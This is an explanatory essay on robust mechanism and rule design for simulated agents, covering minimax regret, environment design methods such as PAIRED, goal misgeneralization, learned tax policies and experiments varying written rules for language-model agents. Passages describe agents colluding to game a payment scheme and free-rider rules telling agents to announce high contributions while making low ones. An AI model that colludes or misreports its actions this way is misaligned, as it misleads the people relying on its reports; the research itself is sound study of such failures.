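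With N agents and T rounds, the total paid above the cost of the work grows no faster than N√T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the process runs four times as long, the total excess roughly doubles and the excess per round halves. With a high probability that the designer can choose, this bound holds and honesty is the best choice for every agent in every round. Han and colleagues also prove that no adaptive mechanism meeting the same conditions can improve on N√T in general. They call the excess "regret", but it is a sum over time, unlike the regret in the minimax criterion.

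In 1,000 simulated runs, each with three agents and a million rounds, honesty was always the best choice. But the agents were honest by design, and the researchers only checked afterwards that no other strategy would have paid more. The expert was also expensive, because each label cost 3 and the initial period lasted on the order of 100,000 rounds. That comes to roughly a third of what three agents would cost for the whole million rounds.

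The method assumes that agents maximize their expected payment, are indifferent to risk and think only about the current round. Each agent must also expect the others to be honest. If both agents in the example always report "cat", they match every time without looking at an image. Random pairing makes it harder for two agents to collude, but it doesn't help if the whole group agrees to report "cat". Agents that can exchange messages, like those in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, might well reach such an agreement.

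Han and colleagues also assume that each agent's accuracy stays constant and that the designer knows the cost of looking. They note that agents stay honest when accuracy changes, as long as the true distribution remains inside the ambiguity set, and that the designer can enlarge the set for more protection. But the set normally shrinks over time, and the last period can take up half of all rounds. If accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent early in that period, the payments might be too low for the remaining rounds. A rise in the cost of looking would also change the payoffs, and the method doesn't estimate that change.

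### How large the set should be

If past games are independent draws from the distribution that will also apply in future, the designer can use statistics to make the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 percent confidence. The set shrinks as data accumulate. A designer without such data can instead calculate how large the set has to be before the choice of rule changes, and judge whether an error of that size is plausible. In the example with ten games, contributing nothing becomes better than full contribution once the probability of a game can grow by a factor of about 1.5.

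Neither approach protects against a regime change, a lasting payoff shift while the rule is in use. Suppose the past multiplier was equally likely to be anything from 1.2 to 1.8, and it then falls to 0.75 for good. A set built only by reweighting past games never includes 0.75. Even in the worst past game, full contribution yields 12 tokens, so it beats contributing nothing for every value of α.

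Some sets allow the adversary to give probability to a game that never occurred, which an earlier review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), calls "popping". If the designer lists a multiplier of 0.75 as possible and uses total variation distance, the adversary can move probability there, but full contribution still ranks first until the adversary can move 57 percent of the probability. After the regime change, every game has a multiplier of 0.75. A total variation set large enough to include that distribution would include every distribution over the listed games, so DRO would be the same as the worst-case criterion.

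A more direct approach is to add the new regime to the set by hand, as a separate distribution in which m is always 0.75. The best fixed contribution is then zero. The DRO criterion ranks contributing zero no lower than the conditional rule, even though the conditional rule does better whenever m is above 1.

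## Searching for the smallest worst-case regret

Minimax regret breaks this tie in favor of the conditional rule, which has no regret at any multiplier. But regret is harder to compute than average or worst-case welfare, because the designer has to know how well the best rule would do in each game. For obedient agents in the public goods game, a formula gives that value. In the grid world of Kumar and colleagues, nobody knows how well a group could do. The score can't exceed 0.6, and their best search reached 0.577, but another reached only 0.255. A designer who had run only the weaker search would conclude that a rule set scoring 0.25 had almost no regret.

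The full calculation has three nested searches. The program searches through candidate rules. For each rule, it looks for the game in which that rule falls furthest short of the best rule for that game, and for each game it tries, it has to find that best rule. Most of the work on this problem comes from research on training agents, which tests policies (learned ways of turning observations into actions) rather than written rules.

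### Three learners in PAIRED

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues proposed estimating regret with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks at once. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to use, the antagonist is a second agent that plays the same games, and the adversary builds the games. Each round of training has four steps:

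1. The adversary sets the free features of a game. In a maze, it places the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one by one.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play this game several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The program updates all three networks by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely if it earned a high reward. The adversary and the antagonist earn the estimated regret, and the protagonist earns its negative.

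In PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for walling off the goal, because the antagonist then fails along with the protagonist. An adversary that only had to make the protagonist fail could use such mazes. If quick solutions score higher, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

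Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on hand-designed mazes that were new to them. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against a worst-case adversary and none for agents trained with domain randomization. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the other agents in none.

The method is also guaranteed to minimize the protagonist's largest regret if training reaches a point where no network can do better by changing alone, and the adversary and antagonist can't do better even by changing together. The public goods game shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose both learners always contribute 10 tokens and the adversary always sets m to 1.5. The antagonist can't gain by changing alone, since 10 is the best contribution at 1.5. The adversary can't gain by switching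 to 0.75 alone, since both learners would do equally badly there and the gap would be zero. Training could stop here, even though the protagonist's true regret at 0.75 is 2.5 tokens. Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can guarantee only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every game.

### Why training may not settle

Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Suppose the protagonist has to pick a fixed contribution without seeing the multiplier, and each side responds only to the other's last move. When the protagonist contributes 10, the adversary picks m = 0.75. The protagonist then drops to 0, the adversary switches to 1.5, the protagonist returns to 10, and the cycle repeats. At equilibrium, the adversary would pick 0.75 two thirds of the time and 1.5 one third of the time, and the protagonist would contribute the 6.67 tokens that minimize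 the largest regret. But this mix has an average multiplier of exactly 1, so every contribution does equally well against it and the protagonist has no incentive to move towards 6.67.

Neural networks make the problem harder. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to converge, because small improving steps can lead either side to a poor solution or around in circles. In their method, the adversary assigns probabilities to a fixed list of games instead of building new ones, and it earns a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. It therefore has a single best choice of probabilities for any given policy. If the adversary also learns much faster than the agent, training provably approaches a point where neither side can gain by a small change.

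That guarantee is only local, so a very different policy might have a smaller worst-case regret. Monette and colleagues also relaxed some of their assumptions in practice because doing so improved the results. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments. A fixed list would suit a designer worried about payoffs, since it is easy to list every multiplier from 0.75 to 1.5 in steps of 0.05.

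### Rare games and the wrong goal

The case for regret is strongest when the games that would expose a bad rule are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that learned to go to the cheese. But if the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse that learned to go to the corner runs skillfully to the wrong place. This failure, in which an agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

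The theorems concern a "proxy" goal, such as reaching the corner, that usually calls for the same behavior as the true goal. Scores run from 0 to 1. A game is distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can score more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. Distinguishing games make up a share α of the training games and a larger share β of the games the agent plays after training. Since training is never perfect, the theorems consider every policy that comes within ε of the best possible value of the training objective.

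- If the objective is the average score and α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy and falls more than βC short of the best average in use. It can lose at most 1 point in each distinguishing game, which costs it at most α in training.
- If the objective is the smallest worst-case regret, every such policy comes within ε of the best average in use, whatever the mix of games.

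The second result assumes that the agent can see which game it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every game, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in any game. If the agent can't see which game it is in, the bound is ε plus the smallest possible worst-case regret.

The same contrast appears in the public goods game. If 1 percent of games have a multiplier of 0.75 and the rest have 1.5, "contribute 10" earns an average of about 15 tokens, only 0.025 less than the conditional rule. A search based on averages could easily miss this difference. But the largest regret of "contribute 10" is 2.5 tokens, however rare the games with the low multiplier are.

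The theorem on averages shows only that training can produce a misguided policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments in three grid worlds. The cheese is usually in the corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce and all worth collecting, but the distinguishing games have ten keys and only three chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing games in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, then tested the agents only on those games.

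The researchers compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws random games, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored games. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score in each game. The researchers tried the agent's highest score so far in that game and, for comparison, the true maximum, which they calculated with a maze-solving algorithm.

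With domain randomization, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds unless about 10 percent of training games were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1 percent was enough. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1 percent. ACCEL with the true maximum learned the right goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one game in 100,000.

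The other regret-based combinations failed once distinguishing games became rare enough. PLR can only store games that the random draw has already produced, and the edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary game into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing games in the original mix. Likewise, an adversary that can change the multiplier would not need to start with any games whose multiplier is below 1.

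In the key world, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score so far. A mouse seldom does well by chance where chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the harmful games seemed to have little regret. Trusting the search that ended at 0.255 is the same mistake.

The method also needs a correct score in the rare games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the score is correct, but note that designers often get the reward wrong in unusual situations.

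### Better estimates of regret

Poor estimates of regret are a general problem. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the two most common estimates. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's own prediction of its score from the highest score it has reached in the game. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent does better than it predicted. In a simulated robot-navigation task, the researchers collected 2,500 mazes, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. Neither estimate reliably picked out the mazes where the agent could still improve, and both often favored mazes it had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it.

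An alternative to regret is "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the share of the agent's attempts at a game that succeed. It is highest for games the agent solves half the time. Training on high-learnability games beat the regret-based methods in four test environments, including when each agent was judged on the mazes it did worst on out of 10,000 random solvable ones.

Learnability would be a poor guide in a search for harmful rules, though. It equals the variance when the outcome is success or failure, so Monette and colleagues use variance to extend it to other scores. If everyone obeys "contribute 10" at m = 0.75, each agent ends every round with exactly 7.5 tokens. The variance is zero, so a search guided by learnability would skip the game in which the rule does the most harm.

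More recent work has returned to regret. According to Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, the older estimates miss the hardest games because one rewards results better than the agent predicted and the other needs at least one good result. Their estimate compares the best result the agent predicted at any point in a game with how the game then went. An agent that overrates its chances could make an impossible game look promising, so they score any game it has never solved as zero. The new estimate improved every method they tried it with. It worked best with an adversary that builds the maze while the agent explores it, especially in large mazes. *TRACED* (2025) instead extends the regret estimate with the agent's errors in predicting what will happen next. With the right weight on these errors, the estimate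 has a provably tighter error bound than positive value loss alone.

Most of these estimates depend on a learner's predictions of its own score. A written rule set makes no such predictions, so a search over rules would have to compare actual scores, as PAIRED does.

### When unavoidable regret absorbs the training

The adversary can choose poor training environments even when it measures regret perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the agent has to turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. It gains 1 point if it guesses correctly and loses 1 if it doesn't. The best it can do is guess at random, which averages 0, while an agent that knew the answer would get 1, so the regret is always 1. Ordinary mazes are worth 0.9 points, so regret there can't exceed 0.9. The adversary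 therefore chooses only T-shaped mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones, even though its worst-case regret is as small as possible.

Beukman and colleagues show this in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the agent can see which one, it gets 1 point for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one. When it can't, it gets 10 or −10. Guessing in the hidden version has a regret of about 19.7, while the worst possible regret in the visible version is 2. PLR, using exact regret, trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden version, and the agent then also guessed when it could see the answer.

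Their solution is to minimize regret in stages:

1. Find a policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and note which games the adversary chose.
2. Fix the policy's behavior in every situation that can arise in those games.
3. Minimize the largest regret over the remaining games, changing only the behavior that is still free.
4. Repeat until no games are left.

The worst-case regret stays as small as before, and the largest regret in the remaining games may fall but cannot rise. The resulting agent pulled the right lever every time it could see the answer and guessed as well as before when it couldn't. In tests with four simulated robots, where the adversary could also choose an unwinnable guessing task, it scored between 193 and 344 at walking, compared with −50 to 126 for PLR.

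Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have unavoidable regret, and they write that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to steer the adversary toward games where regret is unavoidable, so better estimates could make the problem more common. The staged method also requires the program to know which situations can arise in which games, which is often impractical. Rutherford and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing games for learnability instead of regret.

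Written rules might make the staged method easier. Suppose agents sometimes play without knowing whether m is 0.75 or 1.5, and at other times see a notice giving a multiplier between 0.9 and 1.1. Without a notice, a worst-case regret of 1.67 tokens is unavoidable. With one, even the worst contribution has a regret of only 1 token. Minimizing the worst-case regret therefore allows rules that make agents contribute 10 tokens when the multiplier is 0.9 and nothing when it is 1.1, the worst choice in each case. The staged method would keep the contribution of 6.67 tokens for games without a notice, then search for a separate clause beginning "If you can see the multiplier". The program can tell which clause applies by whether there is a notice.

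### Mechanisms and auctions with the smallest regret

So far the agents have simply followed the policy or rule. If they can lie about what they want, the designer's regret depends on what they report. Hyafil and Boutilier measure it against the best rival mechanism the designer could have chosen for the agents' true preferences. The mechanism also has to make honesty the choice that minimizes each agent's own largest regret. Since there are infinitely many rivals, their program works with a growing list:

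1. It finds the mechanism with the smallest largest regret against the rivals and preferences on the list.
2. An adversary looks for the rival and preferences that would give this mechanism the most regret.
3. If that regret is larger than any on the list, the program adds the new case and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

This method, called constraint generation, would also solve the fixed-contribution problem. Starting with only m = 1.5 on the list, the program picks a contribution of 10. The adversary adds m = 0.75, and the program lowers the contribution to 6.67. No other multiplier in the range gives a larger regret, so the search stops. The method can't cycle like the alternating learners, because every earlier game stays on the list.

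In Hyafil and Boutilier's main example, an arbitrator in a divorce can give a painting to the husband, the wife or a museum, or burn it. Having the painting is worth 2 to a spouse who cares little about it and 100 to one who cares a lot. Without payments, the best mechanism has a worst-case regret of 27.7. If only one spouse claims to care a lot, that spouse gets the painting with a probability of 73 percent, the other spouse gets it with 23 percent, and the arbitrator burns it with 4.5 percent. The risk of burning exactly cancels what a spouse who cares little would gain by exaggerating.

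With payments, the largest regret in total welfare falls to zero. An arbitrator who wants revenue instead has a largest regret of 44.5 if it is not allowed to lose money, and 15.2 if it is. When losses are allowed, it pays each spouse 6.59 if both care little and collects 84.82 from whoever gets the painting if at least one cares a lot. The largest regret is the same in both cases. The 6.67-token contribution balances two losses in the same way.

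Zhang solves the problem exactly for the seller who knows only upper bounds on the bidders' values. With one bidder, one item and a bound of $100, the best fixed price is $50. The seller could lose almost $50 if the value is just below the price, or $50 if the value is $100. Drawing the price at random between $36.79 (100 divided by e, about 2.718) and $100 does better. As in the pricing problem with a known mean, the best distribution is log-uniform. A bidder whose value v is in this range then pays on average

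v − 36.79.

Regret is therefore $36.79 for every value in the range and smaller for lower values, when the seller simply fails to sell.

With several bidders, this random price becomes the minimum price in the separate second-price auctions, and competition can only reduce the regret. Zhang proves that no other design has a smaller worst-case regret, which is the sum of each item's highest upper bound, divided by e. Selling the items as a bundle can be much worse. If three bidders each value a different one of three items at $1 and the other two at nothing, a bundle brings in at most $1 of the possible $3. That is a regret of at least $2, while separate auctions limit the regret to about $1.10. The proof assumes that a bidder's value for one item doesn't depend on which others it wins.

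### What a search over written rules would need

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to find written group rules by minimizing regret. But the criterion can be applied to the rules that Niranjani and colleagues tested, using their results. The table gives the largest regret across their three multipliers, first when only their three conditions are available and then when the options also include nobody contributing or punishing.

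| Rules | Tokens per agent, three options | Tokens per agent, four options | Stability score, three options | Stability score, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 160 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Voted | 106 | 106 | **0.090** in second place | **0.090** |
| Evolved | **37** | **74** | **0.059** | 0.123 |
| Contribute nothing | – | 144 | – | 0.120 |

Measured in tokens, the evolved rules have the smallest worst-case regret. They came last at m = 0.75, but they lose less there than the other rules lose at 1.5. Measured in stability scores, the voted rules come first once the fourth option is added, because the score's scale is half as large at 0.75 as at 1.5, so each lost token counts twice as much. The designer would therefore have to choose a welfare measure before the search and look thoroughly for good rules at every multiplier. A conditional rule that agents obeyed without punishing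 anyone would have almost no regret on either measure.

A regret-based search could combine constraint generation with the evolutionary search of Kumar and colleagues:

1. An adversary proposes a payoff setting, such as a multiplier of 0.75.
2. A separate search looks for the best rule set for that setting alone. The program runs the winner again on new random seeds, to avoid selection bias, and records the average as the reference score.
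3. The main search tests each candidate in every setting on the list. Its score is the largest gap between the reference score and its own.
4. If any candidate beats a reference score, the program raises that reference and ranks the candidates again.
5. The adversary looks for settings in which the leading candidate has a larger gap, and the program adds them to the list.

As in a randomized search, the agents would need a way to observe the payoffs. Without one, the search could at best find a compromise, such as contributing 6.67 tokens.

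This approach takes a lot of computation because of the separate searches. The original search took about 180 simulations, two for each of roughly 90 candidates. Suppose the adversary proposes ten settings, the five with the largest gaps stay on the list, and the main search runs each candidate five times in each of those five.

| Part of the search | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Ten separate searches for reference rules | 1,800 |
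| Ten new runs of each reference rule | 100 |
| Main search: 90 candidates, five settings, five runs | 2,250 |
| Total | 4,150 |

This is 23 times the original number and nearly four times the number needed for a randomized search with 12 games per candidate. At the original prices it would cost about $1,200 to $2,300. If each simulation took two hours, running them one after another would take almost a year, so the designer would have to run many in parallel. These estimates don't include retesting old candidates whenever the list changes.

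The program can save computation by dropping a candidate as soon as one setting shows a gap clearly larger than the leader's largest gap, because further tests can't reduce the candidate's largest gap. For example, it would drop "contribute 10" after a few runs at m = 0.75 once the search had found a conditional rule. In simple games, the designer can also calculate the best possible welfare and skip the separate searches, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their mazes. But if no rule can reach the calculated maximum, the difference acts like unavoidable regret and could draw the search towards games where no improvement is possible.

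The closest published research is Kumar and colleagues' work on rival factions, in which the adversary changes the opposing agents' rules but not the payoffs. They recommend at least five runs per candidate when a language model searches for purely hostile rules, because two runs are too noisy. Even so, their evolved attackers did worse than a simple hand-written one. An adversary that only has to choose a multiplier doesn't need a language model, since it can try every value on a grid.

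## Testing rules against different and hostile agents

Trying every multiplier on a grid is a good test only if the designer knows how the agents will behave at each one. An obedient agent contributes whatever the rule requires, but a selfish one contributes only if it gains by doing so. Suppose the designer fines agents for every token they keep. At a multiplier of m = 1.5, an agent gains 0.75 by keeping a token, so a fine of 0.76 is just enough to make selfish agents contribute everything. If m falls to 1.2, keeping a token gains 0.8, which is more than the fine, so selfish agents keep all their tokens and pay it. If the fines are not returned to the agents, each ends up with 2.4 tokens. A designer who assumed that agents would go on contributing would have predicted 12 tokens each.

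A different language model, or a different wording of the same rule, can also change how agents respond.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model fitted to people's past behavior can't reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people will change their behavior in response. One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated every credit as permanent, but governments often use such credits as a temporary stimulus, and firms hurry to buy before a temporary credit ends. Lucas calculated that a credit typically available for one year and then absent for five could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted, or somewhat less with realistic delays.

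He thought economists could still predict how people would respond to a policy rule that they know and understand. Every agent reads a written rule set, so the agents know the rules, though they may not understand them. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites another defense of the old estimates: people may take a long time to notice a small policy change. This defense helps little with written rules, because agents see the new wording at once.

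The critique also applies to simulations whose agents behave in a fixed way. *ADAGE* (2025) addresses it with agents that adapt as the designer changes their environment.

### Learned taxes in a simulated economy

An earlier and better-known example of this approach is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which uses reinforcement learning to design income taxes. In its main simulation, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, which they can trade for coins or use to build houses. Building a house also earns coins, and skilled builders earn more per house. Each agent is rewarded for coins and penalized for labor. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the agents share the revenue equally. The planner and the agents are neural networks that learn together. To keep the learning stable, the agents practice under highly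 random taxes before the planner starts to optimize.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with the Saez tax, a standard formula from economic theory. In a one-step economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the two gave nearly the same rates. In the larger simulation with four agents, the learned taxes raised the product of equality and productivity by 12 percent. One reason is that the formula ignores trade between agents. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest agents earned less, even though they never paid that rate. High earners also learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates.

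Zheng and colleagues write that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each tax. But the agents adapt with the same preferences and way of learning, and a different population could respond differently.

A later study, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021), tested learned policies in changed environments, but not with different types of agents. It simulated US states choosing pandemic restrictions and a federal government choosing subsidies, then varied how strongly infections and unemployment respond to restrictions. The learned policies still beat the real policies under most of these changes.

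### Training against the worst response

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, found that the learned taxes often did poorly with new types of agent. They proposed to train the planner against the worst response that agents could plausibly make. The designer chooses the rule r that maximizes

the minimum of W(r, x) over all x in X(r),

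where x is the agents' joint behavior. X(r) contains every x in which no agent could gain more than ε by switching to another action on its own. It therefore covers agents that make small mistakes, and agents whose payoffs differ slightly from the designer's estimate.

At m = 1.5, with a fine of 0.76 per kept token, an agent that keeps all ten tokens loses only 0.1 tokens a round compared with contributing them. If agents may give up as much as 0.5 tokens a round (ε = 0.5), the worst response is for everyone to keep everything, which leaves 2.4 tokens each. With a fine of 1 token, an agent can keep at most two tokens within that limit, and the worst outcome is 12 tokens each. The higher fine also works when m falls to 1.2.

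Finding the worst response exactly is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that a program can quickly find an approximate one in "smooth" games, where selfish behavior can't be much worse for the group than the best coordinated behavior. For larger simulations they use a simpler version without the full guarantee:

1. The program proposes a policy for the planner.
2. It trains the agents under this policy. Each agent's reward is its own payoff times a weight λ, minus the planner's welfare.
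3. It estimates how much each agent could gain by changing its behavior alone, and adjusts λ to keep this gain within the limit. A higher λ makes an agent more selfish and less hostile.
4. It scores the policy by the welfare that results, and uses the score to improve the policy by reinforcement learning.

The researchers first tested the method in a game with random payoffs for a planner and three other players. Against the original type of agent, the robust planner averaged 221 points, compared with 104 for a planner with ordinary training. Against strongly hostile agents, the robust planner scored −53 and the ordinary one −232. The results were noisy, even though they trained each planner 20 times and kept the best ten.

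The tax experiments changed the agents in two ways. One was to change η, which was originally 0.23. A higher η makes an agent more risk-averse, so additional coins matter less to it as it gets richer. The other was to make agents noisier by giving them a bonus for random behavior during training that was 10 or 100 times the original. The table gives welfare, measured as equality times productivity. The last column gives each policy's largest shortfall from the best score in any column.

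| Tax policy | Original agents | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | Noisy (10×) | Noisy (100×) | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 | 156 |
| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 | 51 |
| Saez | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 | 86 |
| AI Economist, trained on original agents | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 | 66 |
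| AI Economist, trained on the type tested | 386 | 683 | 543 | 137 | 263 | 135 | – |
| Robust training | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 | **37** |

With slightly more risk-averse agents (η = 0.27), the original AI Economist did worse than no taxes. A tax trained on the noisiest agents did even more damage when used with the original ones, scoring only 104, about a third of the score without taxes. But poor transfer can't fully explain the result at η = 0.27, because a tax trained on those same agents scored only 137. The training itself seems to have worked badly there.

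Zhao and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the robust tax comes within a standard error of the best policy for every type of agent. It scored 646 to the best policy's 683 at η = 0.11, and 164 to 189 at η = 0.27, with standard errors below 10. Its largest shortfall is still the smallest of any tax they tested, so it would be the minimax-regret choice. In percentage terms, the largest shortfall is about 13 percent for both the robust tax and the Saez tax, a simple formula that didn't depend on the training agents.

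### Inferring what the agents are like

Later simulations used more varied agents. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play workers with invented biographies, and another language model proposes taxes based on the US federal brackets.

A designer that can watch the agents may not need one policy that suits every type. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner to infer agents' hidden traits, such as skills and preferences, from their behavior. One network uses complete records of past games to infer traits that help predict what happens next. A second learns to estimate the same traits from the early part of a game, since the planner must act before the game is over. The planner trains both in the real environment and in a learned model that predicts how agents with those traits will respond.

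In one test, the planner divides four agents into teams, which it can change every ten steps. Each agent produces one resource that it can't store, and it earns rewards by storing a different resource that a teammate can produce. Larger teams incur a larger maintenance penalty, so the best grouping depends on who produces what, which the planner can't see. The method earned higher rewards with less training than earlier learning methods, here and in a task about where to build facilities. In the AI Economist's tax problem, it achieved about the same productivity as a standard method, with more equality.

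Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent's traits stay fixed. In the team game, the agents always come from the same four types, so the planner only has to recognize which types are present. A new language model could behave unlike any type in the training data. A change in payoffs could also make the same agent behave differently, and the planner might mistake this for a change in the agent's traits.

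### Factions that revise their rules in turn

In robust training, hostile agents serve only to improve the planner. Kumar and colleagues instead gave two rival factions written rules and let both sides improve. Three cooperators and three free-riders play 20 rounds of a public goods game, each starting with 100 tokens. The cooperators' first rules require them to contribute at least 60 percent of their tokens and punish persistent free-riders. The free-riders' rules limit contributions to 15 percent in most rounds and require agents to announce high contributions but make low ones. In each of 30 generations, a language model revises the cooperators' rules against the current free-riders, then the free-riders' rules against the new cooperators.

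At m = 1.5, the cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free-riders' from 0.177 to 0.782. The free-riders caught up by generation 18. Kumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with other multipliers:

| Multiplier | Generations | Cooperators' final score | Free-riders' final score | Free-riders' average lead, last five generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26 | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.005 |
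| 1.5 | 30 | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.005 |
| 2.0 | 30 | 0.785 | 0.767 | −0.018 |
| 3.0 | 30 | 0.778 | 0.800 | −0.027 |

The two sides ended nearly level every time, but this doesn't show that either side's rules would still work if the payoffs changed, because the search evolved new rules at each multiplier. Niranjani and colleagues instead kept one rule set and changed the game. The multiplier also never fell below 1, so contributing always helped the group.

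It is also doubtful how much conflict remained. Each faction's score is

0.5 × use of the pool + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × free-riding within the faction.

Nobody can die in this game, so the survival term is always 0.3 and the highest possible score is 0.8. Both factions ended close to that maximum. The formula penalizes the free-riders for free-riding among themselves and rewards use of the pool, so it pushes them towards cooperation. When Kumar and colleagues instead rewarded the free-riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, and started them with openly hostile rules, the cooperators averaged about 0.20. (This average leaves out nine generations in which faulty code reduced both scores to zero.)

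The choice of score mattered in the grid world too. One side kept the cooperative rules from the original study, while the other side's rules evolved from a set that called for sabotage. Each side's score depended only on its own building progress, survival and infighting, so harming the other side earned nothing. The second side learned to build its own projects instead. The correlation between the two sides' scores was 0.088, but it should have been negative if they were really opposed.

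To create a conflict, the researchers rewarded each side for its own score minus its opponent's. The cooperative rules still led in all 30 generations, by 0.27 on average and never by less than 0.079. When both sides could evolve, they scored about the same on average. But when the hostile side could observe all six agents and the other side only its own three, the hostile side finished 0.415 ahead.

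Changing the game protected the cooperators without any change to their rules. Kumar and colleagues cut the success rate of lone attacks from 25 to 5 percent and raised the rate to 60 percent for attackers with an ally next to the target. The cooperative side's average lead grew from 0.27 to 0.66 because the attackers rarely managed to coordinate.

Kumar and colleagues say they are not claiming that rules evolved against opponents are more robust than rules evolved for cooperation alone. They would have to test both against a new opponent, which they have not done. Their main results also come from single searches, with two simulated games per candidate.

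### Changing one rule and keeping the agents

A more direct way to learn what a rule does is to change only that rule. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) does this with a game about shared responsibility. Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a common target, which they can always do if they cooperate. If they are still short at the end, all remaining agents are eliminated. The rule that varies decides who is eliminated after an earlier failed round: nobody, a random agent, the agent with the most votes against it, the poorest agent or the richest.

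Chen tested all five rules on seven language models in 228 settings that differed in their targets and divisions of resources. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated. The last two rows are calculated from these averages. Regret here means the difference from the safest rule for the same model.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest | Gap between rules |
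|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 | 58 |
| Average | 9 | 19 | 33 | 36 | 32 | – |
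| Largest regret | 32 | 21 | 53 | 48 | 58 | – |

The choice of rule changed the elimination rate by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the most dangerous for four other models. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any setting.

A designer who doesn't know which model will run the agents can choose a rule by the same criteria used for unknown payoffs. Waiting until the end has the lowest average. Random elimination has the smallest maximum regret and a slightly better worst result (40 percent against 41), although it isn't the safest rule for any single model.

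Other experiments also found that rules have large effects. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026), a single model's task performance varied by more than 57 percentage points across seven forms of government, and the ranking of these forms changed between models and tasks. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) varied only the rules of exchange in a simulated market, keeping the agents and payoffs fixed, and found an effect comparable to large differences between model families. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) found that the structure of authority in simulated governments affected corruption more than the choice of model did, at least among models that were not already near the limit of the scale.

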